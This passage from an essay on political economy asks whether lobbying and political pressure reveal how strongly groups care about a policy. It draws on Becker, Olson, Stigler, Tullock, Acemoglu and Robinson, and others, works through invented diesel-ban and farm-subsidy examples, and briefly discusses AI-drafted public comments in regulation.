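Here *I*<sub>A</sub> and *I*<sub>B</sub> are the changes in *T* from one more euro of pressure by taxpayers and by farmers, and *D*′ and *E*′ are the deadweight costs of one more euro of *T*.

Suppose *D*′ is 0.25 and *E*′ is 0.20. One more euro of tax costs taxpayers €1.25, so they keep spending on pressure as long as another euro of it cuts the tax by at least 80 cents. One more euro of subsidy is worth 80 cents to farmers, so they stop spending when another euro of pressure would raise the subsidy by less than €1.25.

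Now suppose the tax and subsidy become more wasteful, and both figures rise to 0.50. Taxpayers will now spend a euro to cut the tax by as little as 67 cents. Farmers will spend a euro on pressure only if it brings in at least €2. Since the first euros of pressure achieve the most, taxpayers spend more and farmers spend less, and the subsidy shrinks. Becker concluded that efficient policies have an advantage in politics. He didn't need to assume that anyone in government cares about efficiency, because the losers from a wasteful policy have more at stake than the winners.

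The same reasoning applies to policies that do more good than harm. If a euro of tax pays for cleaner air worth €1.50 to the people who breathe it, *E*′ is −0.50. They will keep pressing until another euro spent on pressure brings in only 67 cents of government spending.

Spreading a tax over more people changes each one's behaviour less, which lowers the tax's deadweight cost and gives taxpayers less reason to resist it. In this model, a small group can therefore do well against a large one even if the large group has no trouble organizing.

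### What the resulting policy reveals

An observer who knows the deadweight costs can work backwards from the policy. Combining the two conditions gives

(1 + *D*′) / (1 − *E*′) = *I*<sub>B</sub> / (−*I*<sub>A</sub>)

The left-hand side is what the last euro of subsidy costs taxpayers, divided by what it is worth to farmers. With the first set of figures, this is 1.25 / 0.80, or about 1.56. The government is acting as if a euro of gain to farmers counted about 1.56 times as much as a euro of loss to taxpayers. This ratio is the farmers' political weight, inferred from the policy the government adopted.

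The right-hand side gives this weight as the effect of the farmers' last euro of pressure divided by the effect of the taxpayers' last euro. If the two effects are equal, the political weight is 1, and the subsidy stops growing when another euro of subsidy would do as much harm as good. The contest then produces the policy with the largest total gain in money, which is a reason to doubt the figures of an optimizer that recommends something else. This is the best case for treating political resistance as information, and it depends on both groups being equally good at turning money into influence, at least at the margin.

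If groups aren't equally skilled at exerting influence, the political weight measures their skill. In *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, Bullock (2008) built a small numerical version of Becker's model, with farmers on one side and consumers, who also pay the taxes, on the other. In the main simulation, the last dollar taken from consumers gives farmers about 72 cents, so the farmers' political weight is about 1.39, even though everyone in the simulation values a dollar equally. The difference comes from the influence function. Bullock chose one in which the first dollar of pressure from farmers moves $2.50 and the first dollar from consumers moves $1.70.

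Even the size of a subsidy can mislead readers about a group's strength. In Bullock's simulations, farmers receive less in total when a subsidy becomes more wasteful, as Becker predicted. But in one comparison the total fell from $49.98 to $39.20 while the subsidy per unit of output rose from 59.3 cents to 61.4 cents, so someone who looked only at the rate would think the farmers had grown stronger.

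Becker's model also measures everything in money, which limits what pressure could reveal even in a fair contest. Suppose the farmers are so poor that a euro matters twice as much to them as it does to taxpayers. The subsidy is then worth twice as much to them, but each euro they spend on lobbying also hurts twice as much. These effects cancel out, so the farmers lobby as hard as before. Pressure in this model shows what people would pay for a policy, and a poor family may be unable to pay much to prevent a policy that would ruin its life.

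### Competition between politicians

Politicians have hardly any role in Becker's model, since the influence function determines policy. Donald Wittman's case for efficient politics depends instead on politicians competing for votes. In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989), he argued that democratic markets work as well as economic ones, and that earlier writers had greatly exaggerated how ignorant voters are and how freely politicians can ignore them.

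Suppose a farm subsidy costs taxpayers €100 million and is worth €60 million to farmers. A rival politician could offer to replace it with a cash payment of €70 million. Even if the tax to fund the payment imposed another €10 million in deadweight losses on taxpayers, they would save €20 million and farmers would gain €10 million. The larger the waste, the more votes a rival can win by promising to end it. Voters don't have to study farm policy, because the rival has a strong incentive to tell them about it. They can also discount what a lobby tells them if they know who is paying for it.

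The argument is strongest for very large, long-standing inefficiencies. Small ones could persist, because a promise to save each voter 40 cents wouldn't win a candidate an election.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *From Friedman to Wittman* that Wittman is too quick to accept that voters are rational. Caplan points to evidence that people have systematically biased beliefs about politics, especially economics. Random mistakes would do little damage, because voters who think too well of the subsidy would roughly balance those who think too badly of it. But if most people wrongly believe that the subsidy keeps food cheap, the rival who promises to abolish it will lose.

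Popular but mistaken beliefs are a serious problem for an optimizer that learns from politics, because they produce real pressure from people who may care a great deal. That pressure shows how much these people think they would lose, but the optimizer still has to work out whether they are right.

Lobbies can also try to change beliefs. *Investing in Influence* presents a model in which persuasive lobbying moves policy systematically away from what the majority wants. By itself, that isn't evidence of inefficiency, because both Dahl's desperate minority and a group that was merely good at persuasion would want to move policy this way.

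### The cost of the contest

Becker's claim that politics favours efficient policies concerns the deadweight costs of taxes and subsidies, not the money that groups spend fighting over them. Economists call this spending rent-seeking, the use of resources to obtain a transfer through politics without producing anything. Becker and Mulligan's later version does count this spending as a social cost.

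In Bullock's main simulation, lobbying is by far the largest cost. The subsidy takes $41.93 from consumers and gives farmers $34.55, a deadweight cost of $7.38. But consumers spend $41.27 on lobbying and farmers spend $50.15. Compared with having no policy and no lobbying, consumers end up $83.20 worse off, and even the farmers, who won the subsidy, end up $15.61 worse off.

Farmers in this simulation spend $50.15 to gain $34.55 because the transfer can go in either direction. If they stopped spending while consumers carried on, the subsidy would turn into a tax on farming. The farmers are therefore responding to the gap between winning and losing the contest, which is larger than the gap between the subsidy and no policy. An optimizer that took $50.15 as the value of the subsidy to farmers would overstate that value by almost half.

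Bullock's example shows that a lobbying contest can select a fairly efficient policy and still be a very expensive way of finding it. Its numbers are invented, so it doesn't show that lobbying usually costs more than the policies it produces. A system used only to gather information may as well learn what it can from lobbying, since the money has already been spent. But a government that announces it will treat pressure as evidence of how much people care gives every group a reason to spend more.

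Making the groups equally powerful wouldn't remove the waste. Buchanan and Tullock compare equally powerful groups to their road-building farmers. Each group still wins special treatment at everyone else's expense, and the only improvement is that the costs fall more evenly over time.

### Why a group might refuse the cash

Wittman's rival politician assumed farmers would accept €70 million in cash instead of a subsidy worth €60 million. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) explain in *Inefficient Redistribution* why the farmers might refuse.

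Their theory assumes that a government today can't bind later governments, and that a group's political power grows with its size, at least over some range. A cash payment to people who already farm does nothing to keep the number of farmers high. A subsidy on crops also rewards anyone who takes up farming, so it adds to the number of people who will vote for the next subsidy.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a country has 52,000 farmers and 48,000 factory workers. A farmer produces €40,000 a year and a factory worker €50,000. As long as farmers make up at least half the workforce, they can tax each factory worker €9,000 a year and share the money. This year, 10,000 young people are choosing a job for life. They would produce more in factories, but if they all go there, farmers will be a minority next year and will get nothing.

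The farmers need 3,000 recruits to keep their half. A young person who expects them to succeed would earn €91,000 over two years in a factory, after next year's tax, or €89,000 on a farm, including next year's transfer. A crop subsidy of €2,000 makes up the difference. Existing farmers share the subsidy with the recruits, which costs each existing farmer about €115 but brings them €9,000 the following year. The country loses €60 million of output because the 3,000 recruits would have produced more in factories.

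Everyone would be better off if the young people all worked in factories and the factory workers kept paying the farmers. But once the farmers are a minority, nothing would make the factory workers keep a promise to do so.

The model predicts waste where a group's power is in doubt. If there were 70,000 farmers and 30,000 factory workers, the farmers would keep their majority without any recruits and could take the cash. If there were very few farmers, they would have no power to protect. Acemoglu and Robinson note that declining industries tend to receive the most distorting forms of help, which fits the prediction. They also expect more waste in industries that people can easily leave, such as textiles, because the group must work harder to keep its members.

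Other theories explain the same facts. A tariff may be harder to repeal than a payment that the legislature has to renew every two years. Politicians may choose wasteful methods to limit how much money changes hands. Or they may be disguising a favour to farmers as a remedy for some market failure. Acemoglu and Robinson find weaknesses in the last two theories and treat the first as close to their own. They also admit that the evidence linking a group's size to its power doesn't show which causes the other.

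If they are even partly right, an optimizer should be careful about judging how much people care by the compensation their group refuses. Suppose the council offers van owners twice what the diesel ban would cost them, and their association turns the offer down. The refusal could mean that the owners care about their vans far more than the optimizer had estimated. But the association may have refused because it expects its members to take the money, sell their vans and leave, after which it would lose its influence with the council. Frieden's point about compensation suggests that the owners may also not believe the council will pay.

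### Comparing a group with itself

The objections weaken comparisons between groups the most. In Becker's model, a group's pressure depends on how much influence it gets per euro and how much a policy change is worth to it. Van owners and the parents of asthmatic children may differ greatly in influence per euro, so greater pressure from van owners is weak evidence that they have more at stake.

The case is different when one group responds to two proposals. If the van owners' association sends a polite letter about parking fees but blockades the ring road over the diesel ban, it probably had about the same lawyers, funds and contacts both times. The difference in its response mostly reflects how much its members stood to lose, so the optimizer can treat the blockade as some evidence that the ban would harm them more than the fees would.

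Even this comparison can be misleading. A blockade that fails just after an election might have worked just before it, and an association may save its money when it expects to lose. An association may also fight hardest against a proposal that, like the buyout, would cost its members little but shrink its membership. The optimizer would need to check for each of these problems before revising its estimate of the owners' losses.

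Spending can also indicate the minimum a group has at stake. If an association spends €2 million of its members' money opposing the ban, it presumably expects them to gain at least that much from its opposition. This inference holds however skilled its lobbyists are, but it fails if the members are mistaken about the ban or if the association's leaders are spending the money for their own benefit. Spending doesn't indicate the maximum at stake, because a group with no hope of changing the council's mind would spend nothing, even if the ban would bankrupt all its members.

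## The case that group pressure shows who can organize

A group may also spend nothing because its members free-ride, and Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued, against Truman, that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will often organize, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually won't, even if the large group has more to lose in total.

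### One member's share

Suppose the diesel ban's €50 million in health benefits would go to 25,000 families, or €2,000 each, and a €100 donation to a clean-air campaign raises the ban's chance of adoption by one in 100,000. The donation is worth €500 to the families together, five times its cost. But the family that donates gets only two cents of that benefit, so a family that considers only its own gain will keep its €100.

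In general, suppose an act costs *c* and raises the chance of success by *q*, and *n* people would share a benefit of *V* equally. The group gains from the act if

*qV* > *c*,

but the member who performs it gains only if

*qV* / *n* > *c*.

Most van owners are in the same position as the families. An owner who would lose €10,000 from the ban gets ten cents of benefit from giving €100 to fight it. But if one delivery company would bear €12 million of the owners' €30 million loss, it gets €120 of benefit from the same €100. The company therefore pays for the campaign, and the small owners benefit for free. The council hears from the owners' side, which has €30 million at stake, but not from the families, who have €50 million at stake.

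Olson thought large groups could still organize if they offered benefits only to members. The van owners' association might sell its members cheap breakdown cover and spend part of their dues on lobbying. A long membership list would then show that van owners like cheap breakdown cover, but it would be little evidence of what they think about the ban.

Later writers found Olson too pessimistic about large groups. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued that a large group is more likely to include someone willing to make the early contributions, after which others may join. Gunnar Trumbull pointed out that retirees, patients and consumers have won political representation. These are good reasons not to expect every large group to stay silent, but they don't make silence much more informative, because whether the families include a rich donor has little to do with how ill their children are.

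### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler applied similar reasoning to government rules. He argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. As a critic wrote in ProMarket fifty years later, Stigler overstated his case in his best-known sentence, but he did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

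Stigler's leading example is the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He thought refiners wanted the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Acemoglu and Robinson's farmers, by contrast, refused cash because they needed newcomers to keep their political power.

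Stigler believed that an informed public would reject the quota in a direct vote. But voters choose representatives who decide hundreds of questions, and learning about each question takes time. A representative who turns down ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, while people who dislike oil quotas or farm subsidies rarely choose a candidate on that issue alone.

He called the resulting channels of political decision "gross or filtered or noisy". He said they transmit the strong preferences of majorities and many strong preferences of minorities, but lose weak ones. They therefore give an optimizer more information than pure noise would. Pressure that gets through the filter suggests that somebody cares a lot, though a lack of pressure shows little.

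Some of Stigler's own evidence supports reading pressure as a sign of how strongly a group cares. In the early 1930s, American railroads were losing freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, roads were better, and railroads carried freight over longer distances. Trucks were weak competitors on long hauls, so railroads in those long-distance states had less to fear from them. The three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. If railroads were about equally well organized everywhere, the limits varied with how much the railroads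 had to lose.

Stigler's test of organizing ability gave weaker results. For 11 occupations, he checked whether states introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger and where more of its members worked in big cities, which makes a campaign easier to organize. Nine of the 22 results were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results weren't robust. Organized customers did seem to delay licensing, since veterinarians, who work for livestock farmers, got it later in states with a lot of livestock relative to the rural population.

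Economists now call it capture when an organized interest steers policy toward its own benefit and against the public's. The idea is associated with Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on his article, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

Sam Peltzman made the theory less one-sided in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator wants political support and can get it from producers by allowing a higher price, or from consumers by keeping the price down. The regulator raises the price until another cent would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain among producers. The price therefore usually ends up between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so even badly organized consumers get some benefit.

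Peltzman has since added that rules that do more good than harm can still shelter large firms from competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Big drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell. A large bank may accept a new rule without complaint because it expects the rule to hurt its rivals, so an optimizer shouldn't take the bank's silence as a sign that the rule is cheap to follow.

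### Effort spent on transfers

Stigler's industries were competing for transfers, and economists had long thought that transfers did little harm to society as a whole. In the 1950s, Arnold Harberger estimated the loss from monopoly at about 0.1 per cent of American national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. The usual method counted the purchases people gave up because the price was too high. It left out the extra money the remaining customers paid, because that money went to the monopolist and was not lost to society.

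Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), argued that this method missed a large cost. When a burglar steals €1,000, the money only changes hands, but the burglar has also spent time and bought tools, and his neighbours have bought locks. People spend resources on monopolies in the same way. If a taxi monopoly would take €10 million from passengers and discourage journeys worth another €500,000, the older method counts only the €500,000 as a loss. But taxi companies might spend several million euros competing for the monopoly, and passengers might spend money trying to prevent it.

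Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in 1974. In one of her examples, governments hand out import licences in proportion to the size of firms' factories, which encourages firms to build factories they don't need. Someone who saw the new factories might conclude that demand for the product had risen sharply.

The taxi companies' lobbying shows that the monopoly would be worth a lot to them. But their €10 million gain would come from passengers, who would lose at least as much and are harder to organize. An optimizer that learned only from lobbying would count the companies' gain but not the passengers' loss.

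### Stakes divided by costs

A small model shows how organizing costs distort what group pressure reveals about people's values. Becker's model did not specify the form of the influence function. In *Inside the West Wing*, Langtry (2024) uses a more specific rule, which he credits to later work by Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total pressure.

Let consumers be group 1 and oil refiners group 2. Group 1 has a stake of *V*<sub>1</sub> in the outcome, exerts pressure *x*<sub>1</sub>, and pays *k*<sub>1</sub> for each unit of pressure. This price covers everything from finding members to hiring lobbyists. Group 2 has the corresponding *V*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. Consumers choose *x*<sub>1</sub> to maximize their expected gain minus their costs:

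*V*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>1</sub> / (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − *k*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>

They stop adding pressure when the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, and the refiners do the same:

*V*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> / (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² = *k*<sub>1</sub>

*V*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> / (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² = *k*<sub>2</sub>

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

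*x*<sub>1</sub> / *x*<sub>2</sub> = (*V*<sub>1</sub> / *V*<sub>2</sub>) / (*k*<sub>1</sub> / *k*<sub>2</sub>).

The ratio of pressures equals the ratio of stakes divided by the ratio of organizing costs. By Stigler's figures, consumers had $5 billion at stake and refiners had $2.5 billion, so the ratio of stakes is 2. The first three rows below keep that ratio and change the organizing costs, which are invented. The last row reverses the stakes.

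| Consumers' stake relative to refiners' | Consumers' cost relative to refiners' | Consumers' pressure relative to refiners' | Consumers' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 4 | ½ | 1 in 3 |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 in 3 |

When organizing costs are equal, pressure tracks stakes exactly, as the pluralists hoped. When consumers have twice the other side's stake but four times its organizing costs, they exert half as much pressure. A government that sees only the pressure can't distinguish this case from the last row, in which consumers have half as much at stake as the other side. An optimizer needs a separate estimate of how hard it is for each side to organize to tell the two cases apart.

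The equations also imply that what each side spends, *kx*, is proportional to its stake, whatever the costs are. In the third row, consumers spend twice as much as refiners but produce half as much pressure, because most of their time and money goes on finding and persuading each other. So if an optimizer could add up all the time and money each side spent, it could recover the ratio of their stakes.

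This works only if each group acts as a unit. When members free-ride, each weighs the cost of pressure against only their own share of the stake, so the group's total stake doesn't affect how much pressure it exerts. With equal costs per unit of pressure, the campaign for the diesel ban depends on a family's €2,000 stake and the campaign against it on the delivery company's €12 million. The opponents exert 6,000 times as much pressure, although their side has the smaller total stake. They also spend 6,000 times as much, so adding up each side's spending doesn't show which side has more at stake.

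Bargaining can hide pressure as well. In Langtry's model, the government is a contestant and can concede a law to a group in exchange for help with its other fights. In his example, the Obama administration dropped health care reform provisions that would have let Americans re-import medicines at lower prices, and the drug industry's association was willing to spend $150 million on advertisements supporting the reform. Someone measuring opposition by counting hostile advertisements would have missed how much the industry cared about drug prices.

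### When nobody knows who will gain

The contest model assumes that both sides know what they stand to win or lose. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that a majority may reject a reform that would leave a majority better off, because some of the people who would gain don't know beforehand that they would.

In a version of their example with 100 workers, 60 work in an industry that the reform would shrink and 40 in one that it would expand. The 40 would each gain €200. Of the 60, 20 would move into the growing industry and also gain €200 each, while the other 40 would each lose €200. In all, 60 workers would gain and 40 would lose, for a net gain of €4,000. If all the workers knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

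But the workers in the shrinking industry know only that a third of them will gain. Each one's expected result is

(1/3 × €200) − (2/3 × €200) = −€67,

to the nearest euro. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails. Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk.

An optimizer that counted opponents would count 60 losers when only 40 people stood to lose. It would do better if it could measure how much each opponent would pay to stop the reform. Sixty workers at about €67 each comes to €4,000, which is the net loss to that industry's workers after subtracting the gains of the lucky 20. The other 40 workers would pay up to €8,000 to get the reform. In this example, uncertainty makes the number of opponents misleading but leaves total intensity correct. Fernandez and Rodrik accept more generally that their result depends on there being no mechanism, such as frictionless lobbying,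 that turns intensity into outcomes at no cost.

They wanted to explain why business had opposed trade reform in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms anyway, and business became their strongest defender. The earlier opposition therefore looks like a poor forecast, though firms that the reforms had put out of business could no longer object.

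Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that most of them come to regret. Fernandez and Rodrik argued that this mistake is easier to correct, because voters find out how the reform affects them and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they don't learn how it would have affected them and have no reason to change their minds, which creates a bias toward the status quo.

Ciccone's 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* showed that the paper's trade model doesn't generally have this bias. Workers who have already paid to change industries want to keep the reform, so it may survive a second vote even if a fully informed electorate would have rejected it at the start. Ciccone also noted that more uncertainty can be better than less. If none of the 100 workers knew their own prospects, each would expect to gain €40 and they would all vote for the reform. Voters reject it in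 the original example because 40 workers already know they will gain and the other 60 don't know whether they will.

### AI and the price of a comment

AI could make it much easier to organize and to find out about a policy. In the United States, people can put pressure on regulators by commenting on draft rules, and agencies must consider the comments. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that these comments were informative partly because a substantive one took expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so the people who filed one usually had something at stake and something to say. Nearly all of the 52 government offices in one official survey said that comments had led to substantive changes in their final rules.

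The old system also favoured those who could pay, and large regulated firms have long dominated it. Broughel cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who describes how well-funded parties overwhelm agencies with technical material that others can't afford to answer. Under the contest formula, AI would make pressure a better guide to how much each side has at stake if it cut the families' costs by more than the delivery company's. This is plausible, because the company already has lawyers. If AI cut both sides' costs by the same proportion, pressure would be as lopsided as before.

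Broughel worries that anyone will soon be able to produce an expert-sounding comment with almost no money or effort. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general. Agencies may respond by discounting all comments. People with real knowledge would then have less reason to write, much as the owners of good used cars leave a market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

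He argues more broadly that better information won't help much if officials' incentives stay the same. He thinks the public process is largely a formality and that officials mostly settle policy elsewhere. Giving them a more capable AI might therefore produce more rules and more polished justifications but not better decisions. He wants reforms that make agencies accountable for results.

Broughel was responding to an essay by the law professor Nicholas Caputo, who makes a fuller case for AI in government in the law article *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Caputo argues that agencies have become too complicated for anyone to supervise. A recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. AI could let courts, Congress and the public cheaply examine records of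 that size and find the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo would also have courts base their deference on whether an agency properly audits its AI tools, rather than on its expertise.

In his reply to Broughel, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI might help create those incentives, because overseers could use it to check agencies' decisions directly.

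Stigler's theory partly supports each of them. He expected politics to filter out fewer preferences if citizens could learn and speak more easily, which is what Caputo hopes for. But he also thought it pointless to lecture regulators who favoured an industry, because they would change only if their political support and rewards changed.

Cheap oversight has its own free-rider problem. If an objection costs €100 to file and gains a family two cents, the cost would have to fall about 5,000-fold before filing was worthwhile, and each objection would count for less if thousands of other families filed one too. Congress has staff to do the checking, but its members depend on votes and money that industries can supply. Federal judges are more promising users of Caputo's tools because they don't run for re-election, although they can act only when somebody brings them a case.

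## Other reasons to heed a political constraint

Even if political pressure mostly reflects who can organize, an optimizer may have good reasons to heed it. A policy can change who holds power later, and its opponents may know facts that the optimizer doesn't. People may also be entitled to contest a decision that binds them, even if they stand to lose little from it.

### How today's policy changes tomorrow's politics

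Suppose the diesel ban bankrupts most of the small van owners, and the delivery company takes over their customers. The next time the council considers a rule about deliveries, it will hear mostly from one large company. The ban could be the best policy for the city's air this year and still lead to worse policies later.

Acemoglu and Robinson describe this problem with their two-period model. The government has some freedom to choose today's policy, *x*<sub>1</sub>. Tomorrow's policy, *x*<sub>2</sub>, will come out of a political contest, so it depends on the distribution of power at that point, *p*<sub>2</sub>. That distribution depends in turn on what the government does today:

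*p*<sub>2</sub> = π(*x*<sub>1</sub>)

*x*<sub>2</sub> = ξ(*p*<sub>2</sub>)

If *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are welfare in the two periods, the best policy today satisfies

*W*<sub>1</sub>′(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *W*<sub>2</sub>′(*x*<sub>2</sub>) × ξ′(*p*<sub>2</sub>) × π′(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = 0.

Each prime marks a rate of change. *W*<sub>1</sub>′ is how much a little more of today's policy adds to welfare today, and an optimizer that ignores politics stops when this reaches zero. The other three terms give the policy's effect through politics, where π′ is how far today's policy shifts power, ξ′ is how far a shift in power changes tomorrow's policy, and *W*<sub>2</sub>′ is how much that change affects tomorrow's welfare. If any of these three is zero, the optimizer can safely ignore politics.

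As an invented example, let *x*<sub>1</sub> be how far a government loosens its rules on banks, and let welfare today be 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>². If only today mattered, the best choice would be 5. Suppose each unit of loosening gives the banks half a unit of power, each unit of power wins them two units of favours tomorrow, and each unit of favours lowers the country's welfare by 4 units. The political part of the condition is then −4 × 2 × 0.5 = −4. The condition becomes 10 − 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 4 = 0, and the best choice falls to 3. Compared with choosing 5, welfare is 4 units lower today but 8 units higher tomorrow.

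Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is trade unions. Economists often advise governments to limit unions' power over wages, because unions push their members' pay above that of other workers and can discourage firms from adopting new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that this advice is sometimes right. But higher pay is one of the main reasons people join a union, so limiting union wages shrinks the union's membership and weakens its political power. Unions helped bring democracy to much of Western Europe, and later to Poland and South Africa. In Brazil, a strike over pay at a truck factory set off a wave of strikes against the military dictatorship. The strikers' leader, Lula, helped found the Workers' Party, which helped lead the movement that forced the army from power.

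They also suggest that the decline of American unions since the 1950s contributed to rising inequality and, more speculatively, to the steep rise in chief executives' pay. Both links are much harder to establish than unions' role in ending dictatorships.

### Gold in Australia and diamonds in Sierra Leone

Two countries made opposite choices about who could mine their deposits. Letting anyone dig is inefficient, because each new miner leaves less for the others. An optimizer that considered only output would probably have given the deposits to one large company in both countries.

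When prospectors found gold in south-eastern Australia in 1851, the local elite tried to ban mining, fearing that farms and ranches would lose their workers. Failing that, they wanted to lease the land to large enterprises. But the gold lay on Crown land, and the British colonial government was wary of the elite's growing power, so it let anyone dig for a fee of 30 shillings a month. Soon half the men in the colony of Victoria were working in the goldfields.

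The miners resented the fee, which they owed whether or not they found any gold. In 1854 they founded the Ballarat Reform League, which demanded an end to the licences and votes for all men. One group took up arms behind a stockade at Eureka, and 30 miners and five policemen died when the police stormed it. After a public outcry, the fee fell to £1 a year. Under Victoria's constitution, anyone with an annual licence could vote, so the cheaper licence gave the miners the vote. By 1856 they had eight representatives in the Legislative Council, which adopted the secret ballot that year by 33 votes to 25. All eight voted in favour, and without them it would have tied.

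In Sierra Leone, the colonial government gave one company almost exclusive rights to the country's diamonds in 1935. The choice was economically defensible, because the company recovered nearly all the diamonds in the ground it worked, which small diggers did not, and brought the government more revenue. But the country never had a large body of licensed miners with a reason to organize. Chiefs and other members of the elite led the independence movement instead. When they gained control of the legislature in the 1950s, they kept the monopoly, taxed it more heavily and punished illegal diggers. The minister in charge of mines, Siaka Stevens, later ruled the country as a kleptocrat.

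The comparison is suggestive but can't establish a general rule from two countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that Sierra Leone had other disadvantages. Victoria's constitution already tied the vote to the licence, and the League's secretary had campaigned for workers' votes in Britain before he emigrated. Sierra Leone may have had 75,000 illegal diggers by 1956, so large numbers of small-scale miners don't produce a democratic movement by themselves.

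An optimizer couldn't have learned any of this from political pressure at the time, because the Australian miners' movement didn't exist until the licensing policy created it.

### Reforms that strengthen the strong

Acemoglu and Robinson think the most dangerous reforms are those that strengthen already dominant groups or weaken the groups that hold them in check. American banking is one of their examples. Some rules from the Great Depression made little economic sense, and removing a few of them sped up growth. But the financial sector also became richer and more influential. Its profits rose by 800 per cent between 1980 and 2005, compared with 250 per cent for other industries, and its political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006. It won further deregulation and avoided new rules, which in their view contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

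This is a useful warning, but any entrenched interest can exploit it by calling itself a counterweight. The van owners' association could say it protects the city from domination by the delivery company, even while that company pays for the association's campaign.

Acemoglu and Robinson warn that bad policies sometimes hold a governing coalition together, and their African cases make the difficulty worse. In 1971 Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, devalued the currency by 44 per cent under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. The army overthrew him two weeks later and reversed the devaluation. In Sierra Leone, Stevens and his successor, Joseph Momoh, bought support with jobs and contracts. When foreign lenders insisted on austerity, Momoh could no longer afford this, and he sent the army to seize the diamond fields. The resentment this caused helped fuel a ten-year civil war.

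The constraint in Sierra Leone was real, and ignoring it was disastrous. But respecting it would have meant leaving in place a regime whose marketing board paid farmers as little as 40 per cent of the world price for their crops. Heeding the constraint also conflicts with the warning about dominant groups, because the reforms weakened Momoh's allies, who were the dominant group. Acemoglu and Robinson say they don't want a "blanket bias" against good economic policy, but they offer no formula for choosing between the two warnings.

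When a group claims that its survival matters for future politics, an optimizer can at least require the group to say who would gain power without it, what they would do with that power, and how much harm would follow. These are the three political terms in the condition. If the group can't give a plausible account of all three, its claim shouldn't change the ranking of policies.

### What opponents know

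The British probation staff who objected to payment by results understood something about reoffending that their ministry had missed. Political scientists and economists have built a theory of lobbying around cases like this, in which groups have expertise that policymakers lack. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) contrasts this theory with older models in which groups trade money or votes for favours.

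In 1992, David Austen-Smith and John Wright modeled lobbying as a competition between opposing groups to inform a legislator, which can change the legislator's mind. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying often works as a subsidy. Legislators have more projects than time, so lobbyists give research and drafting help to those who already share their aims. This help lets allies do more of what they already wanted to do.

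An optimizer needs little help with drafting, but it does need facts, and the facts that interest groups supply may be one-sided. If the van owners' association supplies detailed accounts and nobody supplies records of asthma attacks, the optimizer will estimate the ban's costs much more precisely than its benefits.

Suppose the association says that manufacturers can't deliver enough electric vans before the ban begins. If it would say so whether or not it was true, the claim is noise in the same sense as a protest against every new rule. The council can make lying costly. Let *G* be what the association gains from a successful lie, *p* the chance that the council checks the claim and discovers the lie, and *L* what the association then loses. Honesty pays if

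*pL* > *G*.

If a year's delay is worth €500,000 to the association and the council checks one claim in four, the association must stand to lose more than €2 million from being caught for the checks to deter a false claim. A group that deals with the council every month may have that much goodwill at stake, but one formed to fight this ban, which will dissolve afterwards, probably doesn't.

Documents are better evidence than promises, so the council can ask for the manufacturers' delivery dates. If the association has them but won't show them, they probably don't support its case. A claim that hurts the speaker's own side also deserves more trust. If the association admits that repairs to electric vans cost less, it has little reason to lie.

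Rivals can also check each other. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give an example from the American armed forces. If the Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, the Navy, which also has planes, may have the expertise to notice and a motive to tell its friends in Congress. This works only if the rival is organized and informed. A maker of electric vans could challenge the association's delivery dates, but the families of asthmatic children probably couldn't do the same.

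### Rare facts and average performance

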